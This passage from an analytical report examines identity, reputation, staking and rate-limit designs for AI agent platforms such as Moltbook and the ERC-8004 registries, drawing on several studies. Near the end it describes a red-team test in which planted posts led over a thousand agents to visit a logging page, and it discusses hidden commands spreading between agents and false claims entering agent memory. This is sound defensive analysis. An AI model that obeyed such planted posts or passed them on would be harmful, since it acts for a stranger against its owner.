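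Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour outage, after which Moltbook reset every access token and owners had to reconnect their agents. The paper dates the start of the outage to both 31 January and 1 February. Only the later date fits the stated length, and Wiz was still editing a live post early that day. The outage may not have been complete, since Li counts 101 comments from the four busiest accounts on 2 February. Li also reports that human-influenced accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people did.

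People clearly directed some of what happened on Moltbook, but these percentages are not a reliable measure of how much. The evidence about the four busiest accounts is stronger. They produced 32.4% of the comments in Li's first dataset, almost all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran them all from a script. Their comments were more varied than average, so a moderator looking for copied text would have missed the connection. For a platform, whether the four accounts had one owner matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the comments.

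### What the main designs prove

Several designs could establish more than Moltbook's link to X did. They prove different things:

| Design | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | Who published the agent's description | Whom the agent is acting for, and how many agents the publisher runs |
| Owner-linked identifier | Which owner account authorised the agent | Whether the owner has other accounts |
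| Personhood credential | That one issuer has counted the holder only once | The holder's name, and who is using the credential |
| Official identity | The legal name of the person or company that registered | Who is using the account now |

A publisher can digitally sign an Agent Card, the file that lists an agent's abilities. The signature depends on the card's exact contents, so an impostor who copies a bank's card and changes the address will make the signature invalid. However, a publisher can sign a thousand cards as easily as one. Similarly, the ERC-8004 registry gives each agent a lasting entry on a blockchain but lets an owner create many entries.

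An owner-linked identifier links an agent to whoever is behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes one way to do this. The agent presents three signed tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent and one stating what the user has authorised it to do. A marketplace could then refuse a purchase the user had not authorised, and the owner could withdraw permission without changing their own login. But if the user's identity comes from an ordinary email account, an owner can still have as many identities as they like.

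*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that an issuer check each applicant, in person or against a document, and give each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. On each site they appear under a fixed pseudonym that nobody can match to their pseudonyms on other sites. A platform could therefore limit each person to 48 posts a day across all their agents without learning anyone's name. But if the platform accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to get three. Companies also run agents, and they need a separate arrangement.

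Official identity schemes come closest to making owners accountable. European Union law requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. In July 2025, China introduced a voluntary national service that lets people prove their identity to websites without sharing their name or ID number. In both cases, the state verifies only the person, so the platform still has to record which agents that person has authorised.

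*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing trust between agents on verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a holder can show to anyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing. A single operator can choose a scheme and require it, but no authority can do this for agents that meet on the open internet, which leaves them close to the situation Douceur described.

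### The costs of strong identity

Agents often reveal personal information about their owners, so publicly linking an agent to a real person is risky. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' X accounts and found that 34.6% of the agents revealed personal information that the owner had not put in the agent's public profile. This information ranged from the owner's occupation to health and money problems. The agents that most resembled their owners in style and interests were somewhat more likely to reveal it. An operator can reduce the harm by keeping the link private, but then has to protect a database of names, which Moltbook failed to do.

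South Korea's experience suggests that the benefit of verifying identity can be small. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company that ran such sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts. The rule applied to human users, many of whom had only one account, so the case is weak evidence about owners who would otherwise run hundreds of accounts.

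Some honest owners can't meet identity requirements. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. An operator could accept a refundable deposit instead, but this would exclude many of the same people, because those without documents are often poor.

People can also sell or rent out their identities. The company World issues personhood credentials after scanning a person's eyes. In 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China were getting these credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for 30 dollars or less. At 30 dollars each, the 209 accounts in the earlier example would cost 6,270 dollars. That would deter a bulk advertiser, but perhaps not a sponsor who expects to make 10,000 dollars from a false claim.

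The price of a rented identity depends on what the lender stands to lose. If a credential only gives access to one forum, the lender risks almost nothing. If it also gives access to the lender's bank account and public services, few people will lend it. Such a credential gives moderators more power over real offenders, but it also makes a mistaken ban far more damaging. Moderators may blame the wrong person, since a thief with a stolen token or a post with hidden commands can make an honest owner's agent misbehave.

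Whoever issues the identities gains power. An issuer can refuse people, revoke their credentials or charge more once platforms depend on it, and a government could use an official scheme to silence critics on every site at once. Meta would have similar power if other services came to rely on Moltbook as a registry of agents and owners. Several issuers would each have less control, but one person could then collect several identities.

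An operator can limit these drawbacks by asking for more proof about an agent's owner only where it is useful. An agent that reads the forum and posts occasionally may need only a key. Voting needs proof that the owner is a distinct person, because otherwise one owner could cast a hundred votes. Owners who pay a seller should be able to find that seller.

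## Reputation when identities are cheap

Agents will often deal with sellers whose owners nobody can find or sue, but they can still look at how a seller has treated earlier customers. If customers prefer sellers with good records, cheating today costs income later, and that prospect can keep an owner honest without a court or a moderator. Ratings are judgements, but customers make them, and the platform can act on the scores automatically, for instance by listing the best-rated sellers first. (Moltbook's karma can hardly have deterred anyone, because agents so rarely voted anything down.)

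A bad record deters an owner only while the owner keeps the account. If switching to a new account, known as whitewashing, costs only a few cents, a bad record can't hurt much more than having no record.

### Why newcomers have to earn trust

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick model a large population whose members are repeatedly paired at random and can each cooperate or cheat. Anyone can change names freely. If people treated newcomers as well as members in good standing, a cheater could take a new name after every encounter and lose nothing. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. A cheater who changes names then has to go through that treatment again.

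Suppose a seller can make 20 dollars by cheating a customer. Being new then has to cost at least 20 dollars in lost or badly paid work, or sellers could profit by cheating and starting again under a new name. Honest newcomers bear the same cost, because nobody can tell them from cheats with new names. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour allows much more cooperation than making newcomers bear this cost.

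They also considered two alternatives. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers straight away, but it would keep out anyone who expected to gain less than the fee. Free names that can't be replaced would avoid both problems, and the personhood credentials described earlier come close to this. With agents, the form of the dues also matters, because an owner can open a hundred accounts and let them all age at once. A long wait therefore deters much less than a series of badly paid jobs.

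### When a betrayal pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that sells a service and could run off with its customers' money. They measure its reputation by its level, which is how good its ratings are on average, and its maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. An agent with five perfect ratings has the same level as one with five thousand, but a much less mature record. Customers give more business to an agent with a higher level or maturity, and a high level attracts more business when the record is more mature.

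In each period, the agent either works honestly or betrays its customers. Honest work earns a fee on the business it handles. The agent also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its ratings. A betrayal lets it keep part of the money customers have entrusted to it. It then continues from a worse position, either in the same account with a lower rating or in a new account with almost no record. The platform may also require a stake, money the agent deposits in advance and loses if it betrays its customers.

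In this model, betrayal pays when

gain > lost future value + restart cost + stake taken

The gain is what the agent takes minus what it would have earned from honest work in the same period. The lost future value is what the agent could expect to earn with its old record minus what it can expect to earn afterwards. Later income counts for less than immediate income.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would gain 500 dollars from a betrayal. Its future income, worth 400 dollars with its present record, would fall in value to 250 dollars after the betrayal, and starting again would cost 5 dollars. Without a stake, the betrayal would leave the owner 500 − 150 − 5 = 345 dollars better off, so the stake has to exceed 345 dollars to prevent it.

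If a new account could attract as much business as the old one from its first day, the future value would not fall at all, and the stake would have to exceed 495 dollars. The model assumes that every betrayal has consequences. If the platform catches only half of them, and an agent that is not caught keeps its old record, the expected loss halves and the stake has to exceed 845 dollars.

Gatta and colleagues also compare letting an agent keep its old account after a betrayal with making it start again from almost nothing. The agent loses much more if it has to start again, because one terrible rating only slightly lowers the average of a long record. When they solved the model on a computer, forcing a restart generally left fewer situations in which an agent gained from betrayal. This favours moderation, because a ban is the usual way to force a restart, and an agent loses most from a ban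 when its account has a record worth keeping.

Nobody has tested the model on data from real agents, and it assumes that someone weighs the gain against the loss. As with posting fees, the owner is more likely to do this than the agent. An owner who plans to shut the agent down next week has almost no future income to lose, whatever the agent's record.

### Why a good record can also tempt

An agent with a better record has more to lose by betraying its customers, but it can also steal more because they trust it with more money. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger in the simplest case, where records change very slowly and there is no stake. For each dollar of business, they compare the share the agent could steal now with the fees it could earn by staying honest indefinitely.

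In one of their settings, the agent can steal 70 cents of each dollar or earn a fee of 6 cents per period. If it values each period at 90% of the one before, the fees are worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 cents. Stealing is worth more, so the temptation to steal grows as the agent's reputation brings in more business. If the agent values each period at 95% of the one before, the fees are worth 120 cents, which is more than it could steal, so a better reputation makes it more reliable. So a small difference in patience can decide whether customers should feel safer with a highly rated agent.

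A stake that grows with the amount of business an agent handles can counter the temptation to betray. In a simulation of the less patient agent, the researchers raised the stake in steps from zero to 30% of the business handled, and betrayal eventually became unprofitable at every level of reputation.

Stakes also burden agents that would never have cheated, because money locked up in a stake can't earn anything elsewhere. If locking it up costs 5% per period, the stake in the example has to exceed about 363 dollars instead of 345, because the agent saves that cost by leaving. In the model, honest agents also spend less on quality as the stake rises, because each extra customer is worth less to them. A larger stake can make betrayal relatively more attractive to a busy agent if the money has very profitable uses elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues show that in the slow-record case this effect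 never turns an honest agent into a dishonest one, as long as honest work still earns more than the stake costs. They did not analyse stakes so large that this condition fails.

They recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses. Even so, an owner who can't spare several hundred dollars can't take part. As with a bond, someone has to judge the agent's conduct before the platform takes the stake.

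### Ratings on three blockchains

The largest test of agent reputation so far is ERC-8004, a public standard that anyone can use without permission. It has three registries. Each entry in the identity registry links to a file that describes the agent. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on the blockchains in the study.

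For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in late January and early February to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
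| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. A single description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. The 3 to 15% in the table is a generous estimate, because the researchers counted the services that the files declared without testing whether they worked.

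The ratings had no common scale because reviewers could attach any label and almost any number. The registry mixed scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and figures from monthly reports, such as revenue in dollars. A plain average of these numbers means little, and one reviewer can move it as far as they like. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

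Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would not have helped much. To raise an agent's average from m to t, an attacker needs about n × (t − m) / (100 − t) perfect ratings, where n is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five more to reach 90. On all three blockchains, one perfect rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90.

Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent, as between 98.7% and 100% had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Manipulation was also cheap compared with the income it could affect. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of a rating. But 70 cents is very little to steal, so the study shows how easily someone could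 fake a reputation but doesn't show how much money buyers lost as a result.

The standard's designers expected each user to choose which reviewers to count, rather than treat the raw average as a measure of trust, and they expected other services to score the reviewers. In May those services did not yet exist in the form the designers had envisaged, so a buyer's agent had little information for deciding which reviewers to believe.

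### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay network fees. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent that currency to each reviewer. If several reviewers' money came from the same source, even on different blockchains, they flagged those reviewers as coordinated. They ignored sources that were programs on the blockchain, since such a program may serve many unrelated people.

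Accounts funded from the same source may still belong to different people. Exchanges often pay out withdrawals from one ordinary account, so two strangers who bought currency at the same exchange could end up in the same group. A company that gives each new user a few cents would also cause its users to be grouped together. The study gives no error rate, so we don't know how many honest reviewers it flagged.

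The method also misses some coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a program, so the main count excluded them. Each reviewer gave ten perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again.

The behaviour of the largest groups makes the overall picture convincing. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70. It is hard to see how independent customers could have produced this pattern. The share of reviewers flagged is less reliable, especially on BNB Smart Chain, where the 59.2% flagged amounts to about 45 accounts.

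The purpose of the ratings seems to have varied by blockchain. On Ethereum, they look like promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a working file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Where those better-documented agents also had other ratings, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points. On Base, flagged reviewers rated nearly everything, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no file at all, and the median effect on scores was close to zero.

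The registry had one built-in rule against fake ratings, which was that owners could not rate their own agents. Its software compared the reviewer's account with the accounts listed as the agent's owner and operators, and rejected the rating if it found a match. This worked as written, but because it only checked accounts, an owner could get around it by sending a few cents to a new account and rating from there. Xiong and colleagues suggest extending the ban to every account with the same source of funds. That would catch careless owners, but it would also block honest customers whose funds came through the same exchange as the owner's, and an owner could avoid it by funding the new account from another source.

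### Requiring proof of payment

Several of the study's other proposals would improve how scores are calculated. They would give each label a fixed scale, replace the average with a median, and limit how many times each reviewer counts. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.) A single absurd rating would then have almost no effect. But rated agents on Base had only 4.3 ratings on average, and an attacker can outvote four honest reviewers with five fake ones for about 1.4 cents.

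The researchers therefore also recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task. The standard already has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody checks what reviewers put in it. On Base, 770 ratings included a claimed proof, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers. The share was the same among ratings with no evidence, so an unchecked proof does not make a rating more trustworthy. For the proof to be useful, the registry would have to confirm that the reviewer had paid that particular agent before rating it.

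Even then, an owner could buy from their own agent, so each sale would also need a charge that neither side can get back, as in the fake-ratings example near the start.

Checking the payments would also be difficult. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 referred to payments into a single shared account, which holds buyers' money until a job is finished. A registry that required payment to the agent's own account would have rejected all 668, including any honest ones. Before a registry could check these payments, the shared account would have to record the job and seller for each one.

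Xiong and colleagues also suggest that the cost of a rating should rise with its influence. A reviewer might have to put up a stake, or the platform could give more weight to ratings from customers who had spent more. A fake reputation would then cost more as it became more valuable. However, none of these fixes deals with an agent that earns a good record honestly and then uses it to steal.

### Capping the money at risk

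A platform can also limit how much a seller could steal. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that does this. The paper notes that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026, so buyers can't expect to know most of the sellers they meet.

AgentValve keeps a network of trust between agents, in which each link has a limit in money. A payment works like this:

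1. The buyer's software looks for one or more chains of links that lead from the buyer to the seller.
2. The system checks that the links have enough unused trust to cover the price. It then sets that amount aside on each link and pays the seller.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the trust becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller with a limit equal to the payment.
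4. If the buyer reports bad service, the trust used for the payment disappears for good.
5. If the buyer reports nothing before a deadline, the trust becomes available again but the buyer gains no new link.

Suppose only two links connect honest agents to a fraudster's accounts, and each has a limit of 10 dollars. Any payment from an honest buyer to those accounts has to use one of these links, so honest buyers can never have more than 20 dollars in total at risk at once. The fraudster can't raise that total by opening thousands of accounts that vouch for one another.

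Zhang and colleagues proved this property and then tested it by adding up to 10,000 fake accounts to two networks, one built from Ethereum transactions and one artificial. The money at risk stayed within the limit. Under two simpler policies, which added up everyone's positive ratings or the value of their past sales, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts. Those two policies were weak baselines, but they are close to how a buyer would use raw ERC-8004 scores.

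The system also uses an entry fee to make whitewashing unprofitable. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee and receive an equal amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", an account the designers assume is honest. Someone who pays 50 dollars for 50 dollars of trust and then steals 50 dollars has gained nothing. This is the fee that Friedman and Resnick discussed, and it has the same drawback for honest sellers who can't afford it.

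The cap limits the gain in the betrayal condition but doesn't remove the temptation. Each satisfied customer adds trust, so a seller who works honestly for long enough can build up a large limit and then steal up to that amount. The cap also covers only the money at risk at any one moment, so total losses over time can exceed it. If buyers don't notice bad work before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can use it to cheat again. This is a serious weakness for services such as research or advice, where a buyer's agent may have no quick way to recognise a bad answer.

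Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by reporting good service as bad. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by restricting the length of each chain. With chains of at most six links, dishonest buyers can destroy at most 5 dollars of trust for every dollar they have paid to honest sellers. They can also keep trust tied up by withholding their reports until the deadline, a problem the researchers leave open.

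The cap also hinders honest trade. In the network built from Ethereum transactions, which had 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, at most 50 of 100 attempted payments went through, and 44 would have been impossible by any route. Nearly all payments succeeded in a much denser artificial network. The cap therefore blocks most honest trade in a young market, when few agents know each other.

The simplest payment would cost about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer. That is a lot for agents, since the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied averaged about 32 cents. A cheaper blockchain would reduce this cost.

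### Credit for recorded delivery

AgentValve still depends on buyers to report what happened, whereas a platform that handles the work itself can record whether a seller delivered. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market of 100 websites. Each site had an agent with a short profile of what it offered. A user's agent read the profiles, chose which sites to ask, and wrote an answer that cited the most useful documents. The researchers replayed real search requests through this market for 60 simulated days.

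Ten of the sites could rewrite their profiles to attract more requests, and some began to claim expertise that their documents didn't support. Their exposure in the final answers rose by almost half, while the user's choice of sites got worse. The profiles barely changed over the last 20 days, so the market had settled into a worse state.

The proposed remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit (DEC), has two parts, Credit and Withhold. Before the user's agent chooses a site, Credit adds a note to the profile of any site whose documents were cited in an earlier answer to a similar request. After the choice, Withhold removes a site if it has changed its profile since registering and has been chosen at least twice for similar requests without being cited. A site with a record of citations may take its place.

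| | Quality of site choice (0–100) | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles never change | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten sites rewrite profiles | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| With Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 |
| With Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| With both (DEC) | 52.80 | 7.34 |

With both parts, choices were better than when no site could change its profile, and the ten sites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained. The share of unsupported claims in their profiles was 43.8% lower than without DEC. Credit accounted for most of the improvement, because removing a bad site helps little unless the platform can identify a better one.

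Guo and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twice, and DEC improved the quality of choices by 1.4 and 2.0 points. These gains are consistent but small, and users might not notice them. A language model graded the final answers for correctness, and the average score was 4.571 with DEC and 4.554 without it.

Registries that publish a single score for each site risk making choices worse. When the researchers used a standard reputation formula to turn the same delivery history into one number per site and ranked the sites by it, choices were 2.24 points worse than with no remedy. A site may be excellent on golf and useless on medicine. A single number hides that difference, while a note about a similar past request preserves it.

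DEC avoids two of the failures on ERC-8004. Its evidence comes from work that the platform observed, so a stranger can't add a rating for a fraction of a cent, and every citation means the same thing. But DEC only addresses exaggeration, not theft, and the experiment did not test it against whitewashing because the 100 sites were fixed. Withhold would be easy to escape on an open platform. It applies only to sites that have changed their profile, so an owner could register a new account with the exaggerated profile already in place. Dropping that condition would prevent this, but honest newcomers could then be removed after two unsuccessful attempts.

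An owner might also manufacture a delivery record by sending requests that only their own site could answer well. The platform would see real deliveries to apparently real customers. To prevent this, it would have to count only deliveries to customers whose accounts were expensive to create, or charge more for each request than the resulting credit was worth.

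## Rate limits and other limits on what agents can do

An operator can also restrict what an account can do, no matter how much its owner would pay or how good its record is. These limits take little computation to enforce, since the server mostly just has to count. Moltbook tried several of them in its first six weeks.

The simplest limit is an action cap, such as 100 comments a day. Operators often combine a cap with a minimum gap between actions. With the cap alone, an agent could publish all 100 comments within a minute, while a 20-second gap would spread them over at least 33 minutes. A waiting period gives new accounts fewer rights at first. This slows down an owner who has to replace banned accounts, unless the owner opened spare ones in advance.

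An entry test makes an agent demonstrate some ability before it can join or post. Ordinary websites use tasks that are easier for people than for programs, while Moltbook's puzzle is easier for programs. Both kinds test ability but don't test intentions, so a spammer with a capable model will pass.

A limit on reach leaves an agent free to post but restricts how many others see the post or can pass it on. The timing of the heartbeat affects everything agents do on a platform. If 10,000 agents check in every four hours, they make 60,000 visits a day, compared with 480,000 if they check in every 30 minutes. The timer runs on the owner's computer, so a platform can't set it directly. The platform can ask agents to check in less often, and its server could refuse to answer an agent that returns too soon.

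### Six rule changes on Moltbook

The most detailed evidence on how agents respond to limits comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau. They collected 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files, dated 30 January to 5 March 2026, from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Twenty-seven were of skill.md, 12 were of heartbeat.md and two were of rules.md, a newer file that sets out limits. The researchers compared each copy with the next and found six changes. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, though the period after the last change was only four days.

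| Date | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | First 24 hours: at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | New agents' first-day actions fell 88% |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell 83% |
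| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following | Posts rose 160%; share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts fell 48% |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. Some of the changes in the table are very large, but for nearly every row, the details behind the figures give reasons to doubt that the rules caused the change.

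### What else changed

New agents averaged 32.91 actions on their first day before 8 February and 3.96 afterwards, a fall of 88%. Almost all of the fall was in comments, which went from about 29 per new agent to about 0.4, while posts fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.57. A cap of 20 comments can't explain this by itself, because new agents after that date used only 2% of the allowance on average.

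The mix of newcomers had probably changed. Their number almost tripled, from 24,478 in the week before the cap to 68,629 in the week after. On 11 and 12 February, agents published up to 148,897 posts a day, while comments across the site fell below 10,000 a day. If many of the new accounts existed only to publish posts in bulk, they would have written few comments with or without a cap.

The average of 3.57 posts is also higher than the stated limit of 3, which would be impossible if the server had applied that limit to every agent counted. Security researchers at Zenity Labs tested the site's limits, and their *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that a new account could post once every two hours, which would allow 12 posts on the first day. The server may have enforced that two-hour gap instead of the limit of 3. Or the average may include agents that first posted days after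 registering, when the limit no longer applied to them.

The ban on promoting crypto seems to explain only a small part of the fall in crypto posts. In the main community, they fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of all posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, which the ban can't have caused. The week before the ban included the bulk posting of 11 and 12 February, so posts of every kind were likely to fall afterwards. If crypto posts had fallen by the same percentage as the others, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual number was about 18% lower, and the ban explains that difference only if nothing else affected crypto posts in particular.

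The share of crypto posts kept falling until 25 February, then rebounded to more than half. The ban was only a written instruction that agents could ignore, but a filter would have been fairly easy to build. Over the 40 days of the study, 64.1% of posts in the main community were automated commands to create crypto tokens, written in a fixed format. A server could have refused any post in that format without judging its meaning, and the owners could not have varied the format much without breaking the commands.

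The puzzle may have worked better than the table suggests. Posts rose from 12,176 a day to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled, so the number of spam posts rose almost fivefold. It is hard to see how a puzzle could have encouraged agents to post. The same update changed the advice on following other agents from "be VERY selective" to something much more permissive, and other causes are possible too. (The week before was probably not free of puzzles either.)

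A post was supposed to stay hidden until its author solved the puzzle. Posts marked as verified rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while pending posts rose from about 3,500 to 21,100. The verified share fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and the pending share rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. If pending posts were hidden, the puzzle kept most of the surge away from readers. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the puzzle a failure because it reduced neither spam nor crypto posts, but their totals include pending posts, and they give no separate spam rate for verified ones. It is also unclear how well the site hid pending posts, since the researchers' own software could collect them.

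After the change in the heartbeat, agents had instructions to check in about eight times as often, yet the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds, and far more posts got no comment at all. The researchers' explanation is that the number of posts grew faster than the number of comments. That may be right, but the week after the change also included the new limits of 8 February and the bulk posting that followed, so the number of posts may have risen for reasons unrelated to the heartbeat.

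We can't learn much about enforced caps from the comment limit of 31 January, although the researchers class it as a hard constraint. Their data began on 27 January, which leaves only four days before the limit for comparison. The limit also didn't stop the four accounts that flooded the site with comments on 5 February.

Finally, the 48% drop in posts in March, from 33,868 a day to 17,616, followed a surge, and the lower figure was still 45% more than in the week before 25 February. The number of agents active each day had also been declining since its peak of 33,790 on 11 February, which would have reduced posting under any rules. The date of the change is also uncertain, because the archive first captured the new checklist on 5 March.

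None of the six changes had a control group. Three of them came within ten days of one another, so the week after one rule overlapped with the week before the next. Moltbook could have answered many of these questions by sending the new checklist to a random half of its agents and the old one to the rest.

### Advice and checklists

The researchers also count the crypto ban and the new checklist as hard rules rather than soft ones, even though both were text that an agent could disregard. Their results therefore don't compare rules a server enforces with rules it doesn't.

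They are more useful for comparing two places to put an instruction. An agent may read skill.md for reference, but it downloads heartbeat.md at every check-in and works through the steps. A slightly larger share of comments received upvotes after upvoting became a step in the checklist. The new checklist also included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and posting fell by almost half. The general decline may explain much of that fall, but the fall is consistent with the instruction.

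A third instruction seems to have had no effect. The new checklist made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of posts with an upvote also fell slightly. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that four days was too short for the change in priorities to show. That explanation isn't very convincing, because an agent that checks in every half hour would have read the new list nearly 200 times in four days.

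More likely, much of the activity came from accounts that don't follow the checklist at all. Among the 100 most active long-running agents, 26% of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes to work through a list could produce a few such gaps in a burst, but not tens of thousands of posts and comments at that pace. Those accounts were almost certainly running scripts, so rewording heartbeat.md would not change their behavior.

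The researchers' conclusion holds in part. An instruction in the checklist that agents execute can change their behaviour where the same advice elsewhere did not. The effect on upvotes was small and the effect on posting is hard to separate from other causes, but the explanation makes sense given how the agents work. Examples may be powerful for the same reason. In all 41 archived files, every sample command for publishing a post used the "general" community, and 63.4% of posts went there. Token-creating commands account for many of those posts, but not all.

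Operators can easily guide cooperative agents with a checklist. For example, one line may be enough to keep an ordinary agent from posting when it has nothing to add. A checklist is useless against hostile agents, so the server has to enforce a posting cap to stop a script.

### How far a message spreads

Even a server-enforced cap limits only how much an account publishes. If a post contains a hidden command, the damage depends on how many agents read the post, how many obey the command and whether they pass it on.

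Zenity Labs tested this on the real site with a harmless request. Its researchers published posts encouraging agents to visit a web page that only recorded the visit. In less than a week, the page logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Addresses are an imperfect count of agents, since an agent can use several addresses or share one with other agents. Visiting a page is also a much smaller step than running a dangerous command, and in the researchers' earlier tests, agents largely ignored crude attempts to give them orders. Still, the experiment showed that ordinary-looking posts could get many strangers' agents to act.

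Moltbook's limits slowed the researchers down. After its first day, an account could post once every 30 minutes, but each post stayed among the newest for only five to ten minutes. The site also suspended an account that repeated a post. The researchers got around the posting limit by using more accounts, which cost them little.

They also noticed that other agents were republishing versions of their posts. This matters because a message that readers pass on no longer depends on the accounts that started it. A simple model shows when it will keep going. Let R be the average number of new posts that each post leads to:

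R = number of readers × chance that a reader passes it on

If 20 agents read each post and each has a 10% chance of republishing it, each post leads to two more on average (R = 2). The first round adds two posts, the second adds four, and the tenth adds about a thousand. If only five agents read each post, R is 0.5, and the chain dies out after an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 posts, including the first.

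These are averages. Even with 20 readers, about 18% of chains would die out because, by chance, too few of the early readers passed the message on. Below the threshold, a campaign can still do harm by starting many chains. A thousand original posts with an R of 0.5 lead to about 2,000 posts in total. But the sender has to make half of them, so a posting fee or a cap can restrain the campaign in a way that it can't once a message spreads by itself.

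A limit on reach stops a message from growing only if it keeps the number of readers per post below 1 divided by the chance that a reader republishes the message. A limit of five readers would stop any message that fewer than 20% of readers republish, but not one that 30% republish, because each post would lead to an average of 1.5 more (R = 1.5). Such limits therefore work better against moderately catchy messages than extremely catchy ones.

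A message's spread also depends on how evenly readers are distributed across posts. Suppose 99% of posts get five readers and 1% get a thousand. The average is about 15 readers, and with a 10% chance of republishing, R is 1.5, so the message grows even though nearly every post has only five readers. Limiting every post to 20 readers would bring R down to about 0.5 while affecting only 1% of posts. This is the problem of hubs that De Marzo and colleagues described, and Moltbook had some very large ones. Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed in the "Hot" list, which agents read at check-in, for more than 17 days. Letting old posts sink would have limited their reach.

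A posting cap by itself can increase the reach of each remaining post. Suppose 10,000 agents check in every 30 minutes and each time read the 15 newest posts, the number in one of the requests in Moltbook's checklist. Together they read 7.2 million posts a day. If they share 30,000 new posts a day, each post gets 240 readers on average. If a cap halves the number of posts, each remaining one gets 480. Agents read less spam, but a harmful post that gets through has twice the audience and can spread if only about 0.2% of its readers republish it.

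The heartbeat mainly determines how fast a message travels. An agent that checks in every four hours sees a new post after two hours on average, so a chain of five steps takes around ten hours. If agents check in every 30 minutes, it takes 75 minutes. A slower heartbeat therefore gives moderators more time to find a bad post before it spreads far, but it doesn't undo what agents have already read. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents' routine note-taking moved false claims into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases.

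### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

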